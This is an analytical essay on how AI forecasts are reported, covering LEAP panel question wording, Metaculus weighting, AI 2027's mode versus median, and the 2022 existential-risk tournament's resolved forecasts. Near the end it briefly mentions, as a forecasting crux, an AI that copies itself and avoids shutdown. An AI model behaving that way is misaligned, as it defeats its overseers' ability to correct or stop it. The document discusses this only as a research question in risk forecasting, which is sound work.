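LEAP's best-known error shows how a panel's disagreement can be confused with its beliefs about the world. The first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. When the paper came out in November 2025, it stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

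The survey had instead asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), using an election analogy. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 80% or 90% likely to win. The 55% is a share of voters, and nobody can work out the chance of winning from it alone.

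titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through the arithmetic in December 2025. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. She should then give the panel a 36% chance of choosing "rapid":

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

If she expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time whether or not progress is rapid, the answer is 28%. Both figures exceed 23% because, when rapid progress is unlikely, a panel has more chances to choose "rapid" wrongly than to reject it wrongly.

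The best answer to LEAP's actual question, about the share of panelists, also depends on how the organizers score the answers. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will if it isn't. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people (37% of the panel). If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 13 people (23%), because that outcome has a 77% chance. titotal instead gives 20 people and 11, which would fit a panel where 51 or 11 members choose "rapid". He probably took 90% and 20% of 57 and then printed the wrong head counts, which doesn't affect his argument.

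| What the expert is forecasting | What she expects of the panel | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress itself | Nothing | 23% |
| The panel's choice | Wrong 10% of the time either way | 28% |
| The panel's choice | Chooses "rapid" 90% of the time if true, 20% if not | 36% |
| Share choosing "rapid", squared penalty | 49 of 57 if true, 13 if not | 37% |
| Share choosing "rapid", plain penalty | 49 of 57 if true, 13 if not | 23% |

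LEAP uses the squared penalty, so an expert's answer equals the probability she assigns to rapid progress only if she expects everyone on the panel to recognize and choose the right scenario.

The reverse calculation is more worrying, because readers see the 23% and want to know the belief behind it. If experts expected panelists to choose "rapid" 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it wasn't, an answer of 23% would correspond to a belief of only about 4%. With errors of 10% either way, it would correspond to about 16%. So the published figure could have come from a panel that thought rapid progress very unlikely or from one that gave it almost a one-in-four chance.

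Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and the task was not restated at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said in a forum comment that he had misread it. If others did too, the answers mix beliefs about AI with forecasts of a vote, and no formula can separate them. This makes the 23% hard to use even when it is described correctly.

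The authors defended the design on two grounds. First, people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so LEAP could not reward accuracy on a direct question, but it can score forecasts of a vote. Second, Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, argued that the design helps to separate one person's views from the group's. Someone so stubborn that he will call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what his peers will conclude. Karger added that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so the wording of one question did little to weaken them.

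They are right that a panel needs questions it can score, as titotal accepts. But someone who forecasts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may expect the panelists to agree but be unsure how fast AI will progress, or may think they will choose at random. titotal suggests asking each expert directly for the chance of rapid progress, then asking what the panel will say, and what share of it will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. The last two questions can be scored. The direct question takes panelists a minute and gives the figure most readers thought they were getting.

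By early December 2025, the paper and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, had been corrected. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also objected to the range of choices. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose it because it was the lowest option. An author replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply shows that experts can interpret the answers, but not what they believe. A panelist who expects almost no progress and one who expects household robots would both predict votes for "slow", so the question can't reveal whether a minority expects AI to stall.

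### What divides the experts

Professional differences seem to explain little of the split in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues tested whether some groups of experts, such as AI company staff, expected faster progress than others, such as economists. They used 68 forecasts on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, and compared each pair of the four expert groups, which made 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

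The authors treat that as close to chance. It is somewhat more than chance would produce, but the comparisons overlap so much that the excess is hard to interpret. With about 60 to 120 people in each group, the tests could easily miss modest differences, though a large divide between professions would have shown up. Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers on 69% of the forecasts, although there were some wide gaps. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

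Replacing some of the panel's economists with computer scientists would probably not change its medians much, and a reader can't guess an expert's forecast from her job. The written explanations show how widely experts with access to the same evidence can disagree. One thought recent progress had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems within five years, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

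In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether forecasters disagree about AI itself or about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave a probability for each of three scenarios much like LEAP's, then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming a given scenario had come true.

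These answers make it possible to divide the variance further. Two economists who forecast different growth rates for 2050 may give different probabilities to rapid AI progress, or they may agree on those probabilities but expect different growth if it happens. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham, by contrast, had argued in 2025 that forecasters broadly share the same economic logic and differ over whether highly capable AI will arrive.

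For growth in 2050, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about 73% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for about 27%. Almost all of that 27% remains when everyone assumes the same scenario. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is contributes less than 0.5% of the total variance.

That contribution is so small because the economists' differing estimates of the chance of rapid progress change expected growth very little. The middle half of them put that chance between 7% and 20%. Their median growth forecast for 2050 is 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, so moving from a 7% chance to a 20% chance raises expected growth by only about 0.15 percentage points. When they all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ran from 3.0% to 4.5%, a range ten times that difference.

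The result is less decisive for 2050 than it looks because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030. Two economists can agree about AI in 2030 and about economics but expect very different machines in 2050, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economic effects. It also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those is more likely can be counted the same way. The first problem doesn't arise for growth in 2030, where nearly all of the disagreement also remains within scenarios. That supports the authors' view for the next few years, but Cunningham could still be right about mid-century.

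This survey also asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match. The average economist gave the rapid scenario 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), describes that figure as the chance that the scenario will most closely match the real world. titotal's calculation also applies here, since an economist who allows for mistakes by the panel would give a number above her own estimate of the scenario's probability.

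The median forecast also differed between panels. LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% given by the median economist in the longer study. The panels had different members, and LEAP's panel answered later on average, which may account for some of the gap. Spending eight hours on the details may also make an economist more aware of what could slow AI down. A journalist could truthfully have reported either number as the view of the median economist.

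### When LEAP expects AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming agreement, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

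The heading in the institute's post gives the median forecast as 2050, but the condition on that forecast appears only in the text below. A reader who stops at the heading will think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. To get the overall chance, the reader has to multiply that 50% by 80%, which gives 40%.

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
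| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability is spread evenly between those years, the overall median falls around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional median.

Multiplying the medians is only a rough guide, because the 80% and the 50% may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 90%, 50% and 10%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the experts who are more confident about AGI also expect it sooner, the median overall chance is indeed 40%. But if the conditional chances go to the three experts in the order 90%, 10%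 and 50%, their overall chances are 86%, 8% and 15%, and the median is 15%. In the order 50%, 90% and 10%, the median is 48%.

People who are more confident that AGI will come probably expect it earlier, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. LEAP could remove the doubt by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median of the products.

In LEAP's usual reporting, "a 25% probability by 2039" means that 2039 is the median of the dates by which each expert sees a 25% chance of AGI. The span from 2039 to 2065 therefore shows a typical expert's own uncertainty, though it is easy to misread as disagreement among the experts. It would be the same if the panel were unanimous or if a quarter of the members expected AGI by 2032. The post doesn't give the spread of the experts' central dates, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagree on the question where they are most likely to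 want to know.

The post also gives two definitions of AGI. The main text defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote requires greater skill, but it doesn't require success in every occupation and has no cost limit, so a system could meet either definition years before the other.

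The main text presents its definition as part of the question, so the panelists probably saw that one. Anyone who quotes the date should include that definition, and should expect the figure to change if the footnote's definition turns out to be the right one.

As with the scenario question, the panelists forecast whether experts will judge that AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist. A majority of experts may take a few years to accept that AGI exists, or may announce it too soon. LEAP has committed to at least three years of surveys, so the panel may no longer exist in 2050. The wording is still better than in 2025, because the question asked for a probability and the post states that it concerns the panelists' agreement.

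### AI 2027: a most likely year and two medians

Unlike a large panel, the AI Futures Project has only a handful of forecasters, and it publishes what each of them thinks. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland is a successful competitive forecaster. In the scenario, an AI company automates its own programming in early 2027 and has systems far beyond human ability by about the end of that year.

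The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (their mode), but many readers took it as the date by which they thought AGI was more likely than not (their median). Their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

A mode and a median can easily differ in this way, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, then spreads the other 50% thinly over all later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2028. She could honestly write a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 while thinking there is a 67% chance that it will arrive later.

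A scenario has to happen at a particular time, and there is a good case for choosing the most likely year. AI 2027 was meant to show in detail how one step might lead to the next, which a probability curve can't do. But its title reduced the forecast to a single year. In November 2025, after many people had already read the scenario, its authors added a note near the top explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

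The confusion grew when the forecasts changed. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model. The Guardian then reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. It said the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as its new horizon for superintelligence.

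That reads like a delay of up to seven years. Part of the apparent delay came from comparing the scenario's date, which was a mode, with later forecasts that were medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030. In January 2026 the group responded that several newspapers had misreported its views, and it set out how each author's forecast had changed. The reporters' reading was partly understandable, though, because the authors had moved their forecasts later and had chosen the title.

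In April 2026 the group announced that its forecasts had become earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as a system so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone comes before AGI, so its dates can't be compared directly with the 2028 and 2030 figures.

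Individual medians have some clear advantages over a panel's. A reader can see that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree by a few years, look up their reasons, and follow each of them over time. A named person's forecast also can't shift because a panel's membership changed. With only two or three people, however, the spread is weak evidence of what experts in general think. These forecasters chose to work together on a scenario about rapid AI progress, so both ends of their range are early by the standards of most panels. Someone who treated it as the range of reasonable views would exclude the views of most LEAP panelists.

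### Metaculus: one curve from many forecasters

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and its figures are often reported as the view of a crowd. In late July 2026, the medians for its two long-standing questions about general AI were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general system (about 1,900).

The site's method gives recent forecasts much more weight. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from oldest to newest. Forecast number n then gets a weight proportional to

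e^√n

For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus publishes the weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities. For dates, it takes a weighted average of their probability distributions and publishes the median of the result. Its October 2032 date is therefore the median of a linear pool, like AI Impacts' 2047, and not the median forecaster's date. Metaculus also displays the quartiles of the pooled distribution, and the range between them combines disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty.

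On a question with 1,900 active forecasts, the newest 100 would have about 70% of the weight, and the newest 200 about 91%. The 900th-oldest forecast would have roughly a millionth of the newest one's weight. The published date therefore mostly reflects recent forecasts, although it is labeled as the combined forecast of all 1,900.

The rule favors recent forecasts for a good reason. Many people forecast once and never return, and a forecast from 2021 doesn't reflect anything AI has done since. But the rule also discounts old forecasts that people still believe. A skeptic who expects AGI in 2080, and sees no reason to change her mind, will soon have almost no influence unless she keeps submitting the same answer, while someone who updates after each new AI model will always have a lot. If people who expect AGI soon follow the news more closely, the published date will be too early as a summary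 of what all the forecasters believe. It may still be the better forecast, because the people who follow the news may know more.

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart mainly because the tests differ, and neither test resembles LEAP's.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, a reading-comprehension test and the mathematics part of a college entrance exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
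| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a harder two-hour Turing test, does well on knowledge and programming tests, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at an acceptable cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus curve covers the possibility that the event comes very late or never, so the comparable LEAP figure is the overall median of about 2057. That makes the gap nearly 25 years, rather than the 17 years between the last two rows.

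How much of that gap is disagreement about AI is unclear, because the definitions and the forecasters both differ. LEAP's definition requires far more office work, since a system could pass every Metaculus test and still be a poor lawyer. The Metaculus definition requires a robot, which LEAP's doesn't. LEAP's organizers chose its experts, while Metaculus users are self-selected. LEAP could ask its panel the Metaculus question word for word in a monthly survey. If the experts forecast a date in the early 2030s, the gap would come mostly from the definitions. If they forecast one in the 2050s, the two groups would have a real disagreement about AI, and it would be worth asking each of them what it expects by 2028.

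## What resolved AI forecasts show about medians and minorities

It may take decades to learn whether LEAP or Metaculus was closer on AGI. But some shorter-range AI forecasts have already resolved, meaning the outcome is known, so organizers can compare it with the panel's median and with the forecasts of members who disagreed.

### How to score a divided panel

For yes-or-no events, most organizers use the Brier score, the squared penalty described earlier. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 when it rejected a claim that its forecasters had done little better than chance on yes-or-no AI questions. A calibrated forecaster who gave every event either 29% or 71% would get about the same score, so the site's users knew something about these events, but not much. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is only fair for ranking people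 who answered the same ones. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the Forecasting Research Institute now converts Brier scores to a scale where coin-flip guessing gets 50% and perfect foresight gets 100%, which leaves the rankings unchanged.

For a quantity such as a test score or a date, the equivalent is the continuous ranked probability score. If F(x) is the forecaster's cumulative curve and y is the outcome, the score is

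CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the answer be x or less?" A forecaster therefore loses points both for centering the curve in the wrong place and for spreading it too widely.

Coverage is a simpler check on stated ranges. If someone gives a 25th and a 75th percentile for each question, about half of the outcomes should fall between them. Testing this takes many questions, because even a calibrated forecaster's ranges will contain anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 independent outcomes about 96% of the time. The widths of the ranges also need checking, since someone can reach 50% coverage by making half her ranges far too wide and the other half far too narrow.

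Recording where each outcome falls among the members' central forecasts also helps when a panel is divided. If outcomes keep falling near the top, the median is too low and the members with high forecasts deserve more attention. If some keep falling above the highest forecast and others below the lowest, the members agree more than their knowledge justifies, or they all face the same large uncertainty. There is no reason to expect half the outcomes to fall between the quartiles of the members' medians, because that range measures only disagreement.

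### Why one outcome cannot vindicate a minority

Suppose most of a panel gives an event a 2% chance, a minority gives it 30%, and it happens. This counts in the minority's favor, because their forecast made the event 15 times as likely as the majority's did. But one event can't show that the minority is well calibrated. They may be badly overconfident, and only one in ten of the events they rate at 30% may happen. Even then, if they gave 30% on five independent questions, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the events happened.

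Large panels add a selection problem, because people usually look for the most accurate forecasters after the outcomes are known. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, about three will get all five right. An organizer can avoid mistaking luck for skill by identifying the minority before the outcome and checking how the same people do on later questions. LEAP can do this because it keeps the same panelists.

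### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts considered 59 questions about threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers later merged the teams so that the two groups could debate, and everyone forecast again. The organizers gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organizers also rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

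The experts and superforecasters barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the relevant field gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

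The gap was widest for AI. Experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and superforecasters about 0.4%, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. The post points out that the outcome could tell us little about which group forecast better. If humanity survives to 2100, superforecasters will have given that result a 99.6% chance and experts a 97% chance, which favors the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

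Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. The organizers had asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of them. He also found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In comments on the institute's announcement, others complained that feedback in the written exchanges often took more than a week.

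One commenter there gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those figures are right, the final expert medians come from the roughly half of experts who were willing to spend four months debating existential risk, and those experts may not be typical of their fields.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't face an embarrassing result for decades. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern is weak evidence of bias, though, because someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would make the same forecasts.

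### What had resolved by 2025

The tournament produced 172 separate forecasting questions, since many of the 59 topics covered several dates. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, and the institute reviewed them in a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both camps had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities from the institute's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

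| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model followed the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

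The figures in this table presumably give the chance each panel assigned to a result at least as high, or as early, as the actual one. If so, a perfectly calibrated panel's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and would average 50% rather than 100%. If the four results were independent, luck alone would produce an average as low as the experts' about 4% of the time and one as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time. Because better language models drove all four results, they were not independent, and luck is a more plausible explanation than those percentages suggest. It is still much more plausible for the experts than for the superforecasters.

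The medians for a later date had hidden much of this difference. Astral Codex Ten quotes the original tournament report as finding "little or no separation between the groups" in their forecasts of AI scores on the same three tests by 2030. Two groups can have the same median forecast while one gives a much higher chance to a surprisingly good result, and a planner who compares only the medians will miss that difference.

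Forecasters made the same error in other contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and scores on tests such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most. In the second year, machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

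Yet across all 38 tournament questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology as much as special insight into AI.

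Overall, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters. But individuals did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have slightly outperformed the no-change formula but did not outperform the trend formula. Many questions favored these formulas because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI questions, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, so the median was wrong too.

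### Did the more accurate forecasters see more risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had shared a view of the long-run risks, planners would have had a reason to favor it.

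This could mean that skill at near-term questions has nothing to do with judging distant risks, or that 38 questions measure skill poorly. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which makes any relationship with group accuracy hard to detect, and random luck in the scores pushes correlations toward zero. The result is a good reason not to dismiss either camp on its record so far, but it doesn't show that the record will never matter.

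### LEAP's early results

In late 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert said 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

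The result depends on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post, so 33% means five solved. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With five successes in 15 attempts, the model's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The panel's forecast was almost certainly too low, because the question counts the best score on any set, but the test is too small to establish by how much.

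A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. The 33% score makes their forecast more believable, but it has not yet resolved.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show a similar pattern. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for a software task that a model completes four times in five. The highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that this was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

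This did not yet make the experts' median of 3.4 hours (3 hours 24 minutes) wrong, but it suggests that the median was too cautious. Their longer-range forecast, which gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, looks even more cautious. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at some point in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to just over three years. Together, the two medians imply a sharp slowdown, though they may come from different people. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, earlier than the experts, so a group that expects slower progress on one question can expect faster progress on another.

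Early results of this kind are also biased, because both questions concern the best result so far, which can rise but never fall. A forecast of slow progress can therefore be proved wrong at any time, while a forecast of fast progress can't be proved wrong until its deadline. A tally of forecasts resolved before their deadlines will greatly overstate how often the people who expect rapid progress are right.

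### The minority on FrontierMath

The same asymmetry affects a minority view from LEAP's first surveys. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems of the sort that might take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by the end of 2030. But 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% on its Tiers 1–3. (Some people answered exactly 90%, so the 23% is an average of the share above that figure and the share at or above it.)

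At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to a review of that year's forecasts by Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark. The review doesn't specify the tiers. About a year earlier the best score had been 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's then-new o3 model, so the review is also too old to show how close the minority has come since.

The June 2026 correction to the problems makes later scores harder to interpret. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, an AI that solves it correctly gets no credit. With errors in 15% of the answers, for example, a perfect mathematician would score 85%, and the minority's forecast would fail however capable AI became. Correcting the answers removes that limit, but it can also raise an AI's score without any improvement in the AI. Grading the same system on both versions separates the effect of the correction from improvement in AI.

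If an AI system scored 90% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 before 2031, the minority would have been right about what AI could do, and the panel's median would have been too low. LEAP would still have to decide whether the corrected set counts, because its experts made their forecasts about the original. A lower score on either version can't resolve the question before the end of 2030.

### Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025

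Epoch's review covered a panel that already expected fast progress. The website AI Digest had recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, so on a broader panel they would have been the minority with early forecasts.

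| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
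| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, which is impressive because the forecasters had to predict large jumps. The medians were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench and seven too high on SWE-Bench Verified. The worst error was on revenue, partly because the survey had given an out-of-date starting figure. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in the year, and it rose almost fivefold from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion.

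Five of the seven outcomes were above the median and two were below. If each outcome were equally likely to fall on either side, at least five of seven would be above it 23% of the time, so this panel shows no clear tendency to guess low. This contrasts with the 2022 tournament and suggests that whether forecasters underestimate AI depends on the panel and the period.

The forecasters did less well on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose as described. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every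 question, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

The review found that, within this panel, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about treating accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that HLMI will arrive by 2030. Some people who expect HLMI late also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but they don't think the scores measure progress toward HLMI very well. A year of correct benchmark forecasts therefore can't settle their dispute with people who expect HLMI sooner.

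### An attempt to find questions that would settle the dispute

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. The two groups disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The institute asked them to look for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

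The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so lack of effort or misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. Some of the changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

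One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The gap closes so little partly because people with consistent beliefs can't expect an answer to raise or lower their forecast on average. Someone who expects to be at 25% on average after hearing the answer should be at 25% already. So if both sides give the same chance of a "yes", and the concerned person stays above the skeptic whatever the answer, the average gap afterwards equals the gap today. A near-term question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides also disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

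Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and would raise it to 26% if testers found dangerous abilities and lower it to 14% if they didn't, with even odds of each. A skeptic who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% thinks testers have only a 10% chance of finding those abilities, and would move to 5.5% if they did and 0.5% if they didn't. Finding the abilities would raise both forecasts and widen the gap between them from 19 points to 20.5. Not finding them would narrow it to 13.5. If the true chance of finding them is 30%, halfway between the two participants' estimates, the average gap afterwards is 15.6 points. If the participants had agreed on that chance, the average gap would have stayed at 19.

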